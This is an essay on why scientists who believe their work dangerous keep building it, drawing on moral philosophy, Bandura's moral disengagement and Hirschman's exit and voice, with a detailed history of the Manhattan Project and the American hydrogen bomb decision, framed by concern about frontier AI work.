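# How researchers who believe their work is dangerous come to keep building it

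## The question and the ideas needed to study it

Scientists and engineers have sometimes kept building technology that they thought might cause a catastrophe. Some physicists behind the atomic and hydrogen bombs did so, as did some biologists in the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Some employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are doing so now. What kept these people at work, and were their reasons any good?

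In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), a talk to an audience that included many people who work on AI, Michael Nielsen describes a party where he met a senior person at a well-known AI startup. The person volunteered that humanity had about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. Nielsen asked why they then worked at an AI startup. They said they did think it was true, but "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

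The speaker names a benefit but offers no justification. Nielsen calls the exchange an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. More often, he says, people respond with a defence that sometimes seems to him sincerely thought out, but all too often seems self-serving or self-deceiving. The remark came from one unnamed person at a party and may have been a joke, so it doesn't show how many others would say the same.

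### Four explanations for staying

One possible explanation is selection, in which a workforce's beliefs change because of who joins and who leaves, without any individual changing their mind. People who find the risk intolerable never apply or eventually quit, and those who remain found it tolerable from the start.

Socialization is the process by which working in a place changes what people believe and feel. But a person may also keep every belief they arrived with and stay because of incentives and how the work is organized. They may have a good salary, friends on the team, or a promotion coming soon. Compartmentalization, the division of work so that each person knows only a part, may also keep them from seeing the dangerous whole.

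Each of these explanations implies different evidence. If selection is the cause, recruits already differ on their first day from equally qualified people who turned the job down. If socialization is the cause, a person's answers to the same questions drift over the years. If incentives are the cause, people's answers stay the same but their conduct changes when the money changes, for instance when many resign soon after a payout.

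The remaining possibility is that the person is right to stay. This is compatible with all the others, since someone who took a job for the house and car may still be doing good by keeping it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) gives an example that any blanket rule against working for an immoral organization must address. Oskar Schindler, he notes, ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the plants less efficiently than another manager would have. That inefficiency is a large part of the defence of Schindler, and it isn't available to an engineer who stays on a dangerous project for reasons of conscience and then does excellent work on it.

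### The replaceability claim

Two arguments for staying recur often. The first, the replaceability claim, is that others will do the work if one person refuses, so refusing changes nothing.

Researchers who argue "if not us, someone worse" also claim that whoever replaced them would be less careful. If they are right, refusing would make things worse, and staying begins to look like a duty.

The replaceability claim and the "someone worse" argument both appear in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical weapons. In Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an older colleague offers George a post in a chemical warfare laboratory and points out that the laboratory will continue even if he refuses. The post would go instead to a man with no such scruples, who would push the research harder. Williams thought that an ethics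 concerned only with outcomes misses the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. How far the "someone worse" argument succeeds on its own terms has to be judged from the history of the AI companies, whose founders relied on it. The replaceability claim is simpler, and much of it is a factual question about labour markets.

The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, used the claim that someone else would do the work anyway as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs in its early days. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologized for having oversimplified the matter and for having been slow to correct it. If a skilled candidate turns the job down, the employer may find nobody suitable at that salary. A candidate who accepts was presumably the first choice and will do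 the job better than the runner-up, which in a harmful job means more harm. Even if a replacement would have done half the damage, taking the job adds the other half, which is still a lot if the total is large. The people whom a laboratory most wants to hire are therefore the least entitled to claim that they are replaceable.

Even when someone else would certainly do the work, a scientist's decision to take it has other effects. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of an essay from 1975, imagines a scientist who accepts chemical weapons work on the correct assumption that somebody else would otherwise take it. Taking the job lends the field some respectability among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science. The scientist also gives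 up whatever useful research they might have done instead. If they plan to work just fast enough to avoid dismissal, they must lie every day, and Glover doubts that most people can confine such lying to one part of the mind (psychological compartmentalization). He accepts that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these side effects may be too slight to outweigh the salary.

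### Telling a reason from a rationalization

A rationalization is a justification that keeps a person working and that they would not give up even if its premises turned out to be false. Nobody can directly observe what someone would do in a situation that may never arise, but three things provide evidence: whether the person checks the premises, whether they said in advance what would make them stop, and whether they stop when it happens.

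It is often easy to check whether an employer would just hire someone else. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a prospective employer what they would do if they could not hire you. A person who has told friends for ten years that "they'd just get someone else", but has never tried to find out, probably doesn't rely much on that belief in deciding to stay.

Naming a stopping point in advance guards against a slow change in outlook. MacAskill worries about an idealist who takes a lucrative job in order to give the money away, absorbs the outlook of wealthy colleagues, and ends up keeping the money. The proposed safeguard is to announce the plan so widely that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or even to sign a legally binding deed. The same approach would work for someone on a dangerous project, provided that other people could tell when the stopping condition had been met. "I'll leave if it gets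 too dangerous" doesn't meet this requirement, because the speaker decides afterwards what counts as too dangerous.

Stopping when the agreed condition is met is the step that requires sacrifice. People may by then have learned things that make the condition look badly chosen, even if it seemed sensible a year earlier. The timing of a revision helps to show whether it is an excuse to continue. Someone who revises the condition before it is met, and explains why, may simply have thought harder about it, but discovering its flaws in the week it is met gives grounds for suspicion.

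These criteria can be used to judge a scientist, but not to determine whether the scientist is right to stay. Someone can fail all of them and be right by luck, or check the premises honestly and still be wrong.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-blame for harm. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) starts by observing that people with the same moral standards behave very differently. Standards restrain conduct only when something activates them, and Bandura describes eight ways of keeping them inactive. In the table below, the nuclear euphemism and the arms dealer's remark are Bandura's examples. The lines about cigarettes and about everyone agreeing come from *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, and the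 other four are invented.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose | "We build these weapons to keep the peace." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | Nuclear engineers call an explosion an "energetic disassembly". |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." |
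| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as belonging to an authority | "The director signed it off. I only ran the test." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act across a group or a chain of tasks | "It wasn't my idea… We all said OK." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, minimizes or disbelieves the results | An arms dealer, on how buyers use the goods: "I don't ever want to know that." |
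| Dehumanization | Strips the people at risk of human qualities | A manager refers to the families living downwind as "receptors". |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims, or circumstances | "They should have read the warning label." |

These categories overlap. Ethics Unwrapped classifies "Silly environmental regulations forced us to hide our violations" as displacement of responsibility, but Bandura's definition of attribution of blame also covers people who say that circumstances forced them to act. An engineer who says that competition left no choice would fit both categories.

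Diffusion of responsibility is probably the most important of Bandura's mechanisms for large technical projects. When an enterprise splits a job into pieces, each piece looks harmless, and people concentrate on their own task and lose sight of what it is for. Bandura gives the example of Frank Terpil, a former CIA man turned arms dealer, who depended on respectable manufacturers, shippers, licence brokers and banks, whose staff could all see their work as an ordinary trade. On Bandura's account, a good functionary has a strong sense of duty to superiors and no sense of accountability for the effects of the work. Professional identity, a person's sense of who they are and what they owe others as a member of an occupation, can therefore either restrain people from harmful work or keep them doing it, depending on whom the occupation teaches its members to answer to.

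Glover uses an example to answer people who take comfort in how small their share of a harm is. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the beans, and the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, and that it is a mistake to treat that share as zero.

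Disengagement also tends to be gradual. Bandura describes a prison guard whose only part in executions was strapping the condemned person's legs to the chair. At first the guard would think about it after getting home, but after 126 executions "it was just another job". Bandura adds that people may not even notice that they have changed. This kind of gradual change is socialization. But psychologists also use "moral disengagement" for a stable trait that some people have more of than others, and a workforce high in that trait could equally result from selection.

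The theory has a serious weakness as a diagnostic tool because it assumes that the conduct is harmful. Bandura's cases are massacres, torture equipment and cigarettes, which readers already condemn. But a soldier who really is fighting a ruthless oppressor will offer the same moral justification as one who is not. The "if not us, someone worse" argument has a form that Bandura distrusts, in which a person judges that gentler options will fail and that their own harmful act will prevent more suffering than it causes. Bandura calls such calculations slippery because the future is uncertain and the person making them is biased, but they can still be correct. Finding one of the eight mechanisms in somebody's account of themselves is a good reason to ask whether they checked their premises, but it doesn't show whether those premises are true.

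### Exit, voice and loyalty

Someone who is still troubled by the work has to decide what to do. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization one objects to. One is exit, or leaving, and the other is voice, or objecting from within. Customers who think a carmaker's vehicles are dangerous can buy from someone else or band together and press the management for safer cars. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that makes some people stay and use voice when they could leave. Much of what people call loyalty at work looks like staying and keeping quiet, which is neither exit nor voice.

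Government officials face the same choice. In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2022) reviews the advice that commentators gave American officials after the 2016 election and counts more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle during the Trump administration. Others resisted from inside. Clark uses the legal philosopher David Luban's idea of a "desk mitigator", an official who stays to soften harmful policies, in contrast to a "desk perpetrator", who carries them out. Whether an official can be a mitigator depends on how much freedom they have to act. So someone who says they stay for the sake of voice is making a factual claim, and an outsider can ask what they objected to and what happened next.

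Exit can also weaken or strengthen voice. Each time someone resigns on principle, the organization loses an objector, which selects for staff who don't object. But Glover's chemical weapons scientist can campaign against such research far more convincingly after turning the job down, because an employee who campaigned against it would look like a hypocrite.

### What the sources can show

Most of the evidence comes from fieldwork, interviews, memoirs and surveys, and each suits some of these questions better than others.

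A fieldworker spends months or years among the people under study, as the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did with American weapons designers in the 1980s. Fieldwork is the best way to see socialization happen, because the researcher hears what people say to one another as well as what they say to visitors. But it covers only one place, as seen by one observer. Interviewers reach more people and can press them on their reasons, including whether they ever checked a premise, but they hear only the reasons people are willing to give a stranger.

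Surveys are the only one of the four that can measure how common a belief is. But a single survey cannot separate selection from socialization, because it questions people only once. To separate them, researchers must question the same people repeatedly and follow those who leave. Questions about general values may also reveal very little. Bandura cites research in which adolescents who differed widely in delinquency did not differ in their abstract moral values.

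Access is a problem for all of this research, because weapons laboratories and AI companies control what outsiders see and what employees may say. A researcher who can enter the canteen but not classified meetings will learn more about how people talk about their work than about how they make decisions. A researcher who relies on volunteers, or on names that management supplies, will tend to miss employees who are frightened or bored.

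Memoirs give an inside view of a decision that no other source does, but they also need the most care. People now defend the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, by pointing to the success of nuclear deterrence, the lives saved by ending the war sooner, or the bomb's inevitability. Nielsen observes that these reasons seem to have played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. If people fail to notice their own moral standards shifting, as Bandura suggests, an honest memoirist writing forty years later will mistake later reasons for the original ones. The usual remedy is to check memoirs against letters, diaries and minutes from the time. These records are close to indispensable for finding out whether anyone had named a stopping point in advance.

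## Los Alamos and Chicago, 1943–1945

The Manhattan Project began with the fear that Hitler's Germany would build an atomic bomb first, a version of the argument "if not us, someone worse." The fear was reasonable in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and, by HistoryNet's account, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States. In February 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out in Warsaw that a bomb was possible. He told the National Security Archive in 1998 that he tried to push the idea out of his mind, because making such weapons was no job for a scientist, but kept worrying that German scientists might not have the same scruples.

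In late 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos was following the Allied armies across Europe in search of German nuclear research. It reached Strasbourg in November, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers there showing that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, accepted this around the beginning of December. The historian Stan Norris gives that date in a comment on a blog post by Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working, and that it is unclear how many of them heard it.

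Work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that the staff never worked harder to speed up the project than between the surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima in August.

Beating Germany was never the leaders' only aim. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes minutes from May 1943, when the project's Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb. The committee generally favoured a Japanese fleet, partly because it thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the "race element" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that flinching now would make a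 mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. A month later, in a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson (1945), he wrote that the bomb's purpose was to win the war sooner and save American lives.

Groves admits in his memoir, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it spent more on making it. He also insists that the all-out effort had always aimed at ending the war. The minutes from 1943 support him, so the war with Japan was not an excuse he came up with later. For a physicist who had joined to stop Hitler, however, another reason had replaced the original one.

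### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick, leaving his wife behind in occupied Poland. Forty years later he described his time there in an essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 Groves said over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt the project was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning for the BBC news, sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected after the war.

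Rotblat nevertheless kept working until the end of the year, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and then asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute it, because the agents had invented conversations and attached dates to them. But he had met someone in Santa Fe in breach of a security rule, which left him vulnerable. He agreed to keep his reasons secret and to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters vanished from the train to New York, and he never got it back.

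Rotblat does well if judged by whether he checked his premise and acted when it failed. In a 1996 interview quoted by another commenter under Wellerstein's post, he says that he asked to leave a few days after Chadwick told him of the intelligence report. He did less well before that, spending most of a year building a weapon that he already thought was probably unnecessary. He told the National Security Archive that he doubted the German threat as soon as he saw how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, but stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

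Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat's 1985 essay simplifies what happened. In a talk reported by Wellerstein, Brown said that Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and that Groves worried about foreigners carrying bomb secrets home after the war. In December 1944 Washington and London quarreled over French scientists in the project who wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team. On this account, Rotblat left partly under pressure. In the essay, he had warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters of some importance.

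Rotblat may have been pushed to leave and also have wanted to go, and the timing fits both. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances far more complicated than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool for his experience with cyclotrons, the particle accelerators used in nuclear research. Rotblat didn't break with nuclear physics at once, and for some years after the war he taught people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat shortly before Rotblat's death, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Rotblat left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark. This agrees with the other interviews, although all of them depend on Rotblat's memory.

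Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the whole British-American project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only one, while Bernstein adds "as far as I know". Bernstein's caution is justified, because the security officers made Rotblat leave under a false explanation and the true one did not become public until 1985. Anyone else who left for the same reason could have gone home with a similar story about a sick parent or a university post.

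Other physicists had refused to take part at all, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography. These refusals affected who joined the project, so two of the people most likely to object were never at Los Alamos.

### The colleagues who stayed

Rotblat wondered why others who had come because of Germany didn't leave too. He collected several answers in conversations before he left and long afterwards. The most common was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and thought that the time to debate the use of the bomb was after the test. Oppenheimer later described a similar attraction when he called a design for the hydrogen bomb "technically sweet". Some put off the debate until peace came because they thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives.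 Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

Rotblat's account is limited as evidence because he gives no numbers and was explaining a choice he had rejected. But the answers he reports are specific enough to assess.

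The plan to wait for the test was a bad one, even by its own aims. The test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, which left three weeks for a debate among people who could not discuss the subject in public. By the time of the test, President Truman had probably decided to use the bomb. Byers notes that a committee advising him agreed on 1 June to recommend using it on Japan as soon as possible, and that historians believe he made the decision the same day. The physicists couldn't have known this, but nobody had promised them a say after the test.

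The argument that the bomb would save American lives was much stronger. Groves later put American losses at about 250 men a day, and an invasion of Japan was due to begin on 1 November. Even after Germany's collapse, a scientist could sincerely believe that the bomb would prevent those deaths, and that belief was a reason to hurry. Whether it was true is still disputed. In 1946, too late to influence wartime work at Los Alamos, the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs or an invasion.

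Many people may have had no argument for continuing. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish the work he forgot to think about why he had joined. This is hard to call a rationalization, since he offered no justification.

### Debate at the two laboratories

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, tried to start a discussion. Late in 1944 or early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on how "the gadget," as the laboratory called the bomb, would affect civilization. By Wilson's later account, Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but came to the meeting and won over the audience. Oppenheimer argued that the worst outcome would be for the bomb to remain secret when the war ended, because nations would then fight the next war with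 it. He said the world had to know about it before delegates met to found the United Nations in April 1945.

Wilson found this persuasive and went back to work. By this argument, the bomb had to be tested before the United Nations was founded. But the delegates met in April and signed the charter in June, three weeks before the test, and work at Los Alamos did not slow down. Decades later, Wilson said he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany surrendered, and recalled that the idea had simply not been in the air.

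The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The political scientist John Mark Hansen writes in *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, that the main work on the bomb had moved to other sites by 1943. Chicago's scientists had time to think about what would come next. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. According to Byers, they got around this by booking a small room with a large anteroom, where everyone "waiting" could hold the real discussion.

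The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, now tried to restrain it. In March 1945 he drafted a memorandum warning that American cities would themselves be vulnerable to atomic bombs. Roosevelt died before the two could meet. Szilard then went to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

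A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck completed a report on 11 June. Franck had served in the German army unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and later regretted it deeply. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make the United States lose public support around the world, start an arms race and reduce the chances of international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its effect. Four days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

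In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. Gene Dannen, who published the document online, found two lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. Dannen infers, plausibly, that officials used the lists to retaliate.

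That month Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the laboratory. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
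| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have drawn very different conclusions from these figures. *The atomic bomb* (2026) says that about 40% were opposed or hesitant, which fits the total for options 3, 4 and 5. But 85% wanted something other than immediate full use, and 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full use. Much depends on whether the 69 people who voted for a "military demonstration in Japan" had in mind a bomb on a naval base, on a city, or something else. Daniels also sampled informally, asking section chiefs to show the questions to some members of their groups. About two-thirds of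 the eligible academic staff voted. The date of the poll is also uncertain. Daniels gave it as Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday. *The atomic bomb* gives July 12, which was a Thursday.

Groves and the scientists' admirers both say that Chicago debated so much more than Los Alamos because its scientists had more time. Groves (1963) complained in an interview that the objectors had had time for "academic discussions", while Hansen praises them for using that time well. The Chicago laboratory's history gives this explanation some support. John Simpson, one of its younger physicists, dated the serious discussions there from 1944, after the urgent work had gone elsewhere. But Germany was also losing the war by 1944, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from having more free time and how much from having less fear of Germany.

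The two laboratories also had different people. Chicago had Szilard and Franck, and scientists who most wanted to build a bomb had reason to move to Los Alamos. Nobody polled Los Alamos, so scientists there may have had considerable private doubts. The comparison therefore makes workload a likely cause of silence but does not show how much it contributed.

It shows even less about why people keep building. The Chicago scientists objected to a way of using the bomb after they had done most of their share of making it, and hardly anyone quit. If the laboratory had held its poll in 1942 and asked whether to build the bomb at all, the answers might have been very different.

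### Who knew what

Groves required strict compartmentalization so that a spy or a careless talker could give away only a fragment. Most workers at the huge uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were producing. Groves put the French scientists in Canada and kept American data from them.

The compartmentalization rule did not suit Los Alamos, where one group's result could overturn another group's design. A physicist measuring how neutrons behave in plutonium needed to know how the bomb designers would use the number, and the designers needed to know quickly when it changed. Oppenheimer and his colleagues insisted on open discussion among the scientific staff, including a regular colloquium, and Groves reluctantly accepted it within the laboratory. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes the laboratory as a hybrid of army base, university and factory,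 where people argued constantly over who could talk to whom and about what.

Unlike a machine operator in Tennessee, the scientists at Los Alamos knew what they were making, but secrecy kept political information from most of them. Not all of them knew that Germany had no bomb in prospect, and Rotblat, who did know, could not tell colleagues that he was leaving because of it. At Chicago, Simpson didn't know that Franck and Szilard were already worrying about the same questions he was. Compton told senior staff there that a committee was advising the president but, according to Byers, seems not to have said that it would recommend immediate use of the bomb. *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists*, a thesis on their political efforts, finds that the Chicago scientists had no formal way to get their demands to decision-makers.

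Secrecy about the facts that justify a weapon matters more for conscience than technical secrecy, because a scientist may understand the weapon completely and still be unable to tell whether the reason for building it still holds.

### Making and deciding

The sociologist Charles Thorpe connects the quiet at Los Alamos to Oppenheimer's personal authority. In a joint article, he and Shapin argue that in a place where nobody agreed on the rules, the scientists looked to Oppenheimer to settle what kind of community they belonged to. He stood for an open, collegial community. Wilson called him "our leader in every respect" and credited his "moral stature" along with his skill. Many of the staff were also very happy there. The physicist Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, said it was really the great time of their lives.

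Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, is more critical of the bargain that came with this. He argues that a professional identity based on value neutrality doesn't protect scientists from being drawn into state violence, and makes them easier to recruit. They see their duty as making the weapon work and leave decisions about its use to the government. Oppenheimer made this division comfortable because he worked with both the scientists and the government, so a physicist with doubts could suppose that a man of conscience was raising them in Washington.

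The senior scientists' own advice shows how unstable the division was. The panel disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb created, but in the same document it gave an opinion on the most important of them by recommending direct military use. After the war, when Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his hands, Truman replied that he himself had decided to drop the bombs. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. Unusually, the authority volunteered to take the blame, but that doesn't mean Oppenheimer had none.

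It is hard to tell how much Oppenheimer himself mattered. Most of the tributes come from physicists looking back on a success, and Thorpe and Shapin acknowledge that not everyone at Los Alamos saw him that way. At Chicago, Compton drew much the same line between scientists and government, and he sat on the same panel, yet his staff argued with him. Perhaps he had less influence over people than Oppenheimer did, or perhaps his staff had more free time.

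### Igniting the atmosphere

The project's leaders did treat one danger as a possible reason to stop. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, while Bethe and others started calculating whether this could happen.

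The method was to compare two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, mainly because fast electrons give off light when nuclei deflect them. In a simplified form, for each unit of volume:

- energy gained ≈ ½ × n² × (reaction rate at temperature T) × (energy per reaction)
- energy lost ≈ constant × n² × Z³ × √T

Here n is the number of nuclei per unit of volume and Z is the charge of each nucleus, which is 7 for nitrogen. The gain and the loss depend on density in the same way, so density cancels out and the comparison depends on temperature. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature that a bomb can produce. Nitrogen's high charge makes this less likely because it makes the radiation losses large.

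Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures. In the fullest surviving version of the argument, a Los Alamos report from 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller therefore made assumptions that favoured ignition. They still found that energy losses exceeded gains, but they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor. By then, the United States had exploded several atomic bombs.

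A popular story adds that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 magazine article that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton instead approves the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. This figure is nine times smaller, and it is a result rather than a limit. Horgan's source is a 1975 article about Buck's. In a later retelling, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck this.

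The number is poorly sourced. It comes from a novelist's account of a conversation with Compton some seventeen years after the event, and retellings have garbled it since. The calculation is also a strange source for such a number, since it compares gains with losses and doesn't produce odds. In his 1956 memoir, Compton gave a more believable version without a figure. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. If he remembered correctly, this was a real stopping condition, named in advance, but the people who wanted to build the bomb would judge whether it had been met.

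According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In 1991 he told Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not happen. Before the test, he worried instead that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might not work.

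## The hydrogen bomb in the United States and the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American physicists then had to decide whether to build a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, and a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make heavy forms of hydrogen fuse. The fuel is cheap and the builders can keep adding more, so only the difficulty of carrying the bomb limits its power. Several people who helped to build it had first recorded their objections, so their reasons can be compared with what they did next.

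### The committee's advice

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met for two days, and none of the eight members present would endorse such an effort. They declined even though the committee gave a concerted attempt a better than even chance of success within five years. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he would need good arguments to oppose it.

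The committee's members were not pacifists either, and in the same report they urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They objected to a bomb too large to aim at anything smaller than a city. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Hans Bethe explained that the radius of blast damage grows as the cube root of the energy released, so the area grows as the two-thirds power. A bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing ones would therefore devastate about 20 to 100 times the area, the range the committee gave.

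Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a majority annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced". They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex in harsher language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries would probably detect a violation even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to know that it worked.

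Oppenheimer signed the majority annex, but his view was less settled than that suggests. Nine days earlier he had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or could reach a target except by ox cart, and he worried that the country would come to rely on it for safety. The letter came out at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. Polenberg (2002) edited the transcript as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. In an exchange reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

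The Atomic Energy Commission normally decided on new weapons itself, but it referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to the president, as its report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead.

In the autumn of 1950 Oppenheimer offered to step down as chairman because he was now advising on a project he had opposed, but two commissioners urged him to stay, and he did. The committee's members had argued against the bomb and lost, and from then on they advised on how to build it. Oppenheimer testified that their reports never again raised the moral and political questions.

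### "Technically sweet"

When Truman made his decision, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, its chief advocate, had a design now called the classical Super, in which an atomic explosion would ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's group had made mistakes in its calculations and that the design would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Further calculations by Ulam and Fermi made the design look worse. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller worked out a different approach, using radiation from the atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel.

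Supporters and objectors met at Princeton that June, with Oppenheimer presiding. Bethe gave the main presentation. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalled that Teller expected Oppenheimer and Rabi to accept the idea more readily if it came from Bethe. Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the Commission, testified that after two days everyone in the room was enthusiastic, including Oppenheimer. Four days later Dean committed to a new plant without having the money for it. The United States tested the design in November 1952.

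At the hearing, Oppenheimer described the change by saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. He added that the same had happened with the atomic bomb. Later he called the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and said the only remaining issue was the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb.

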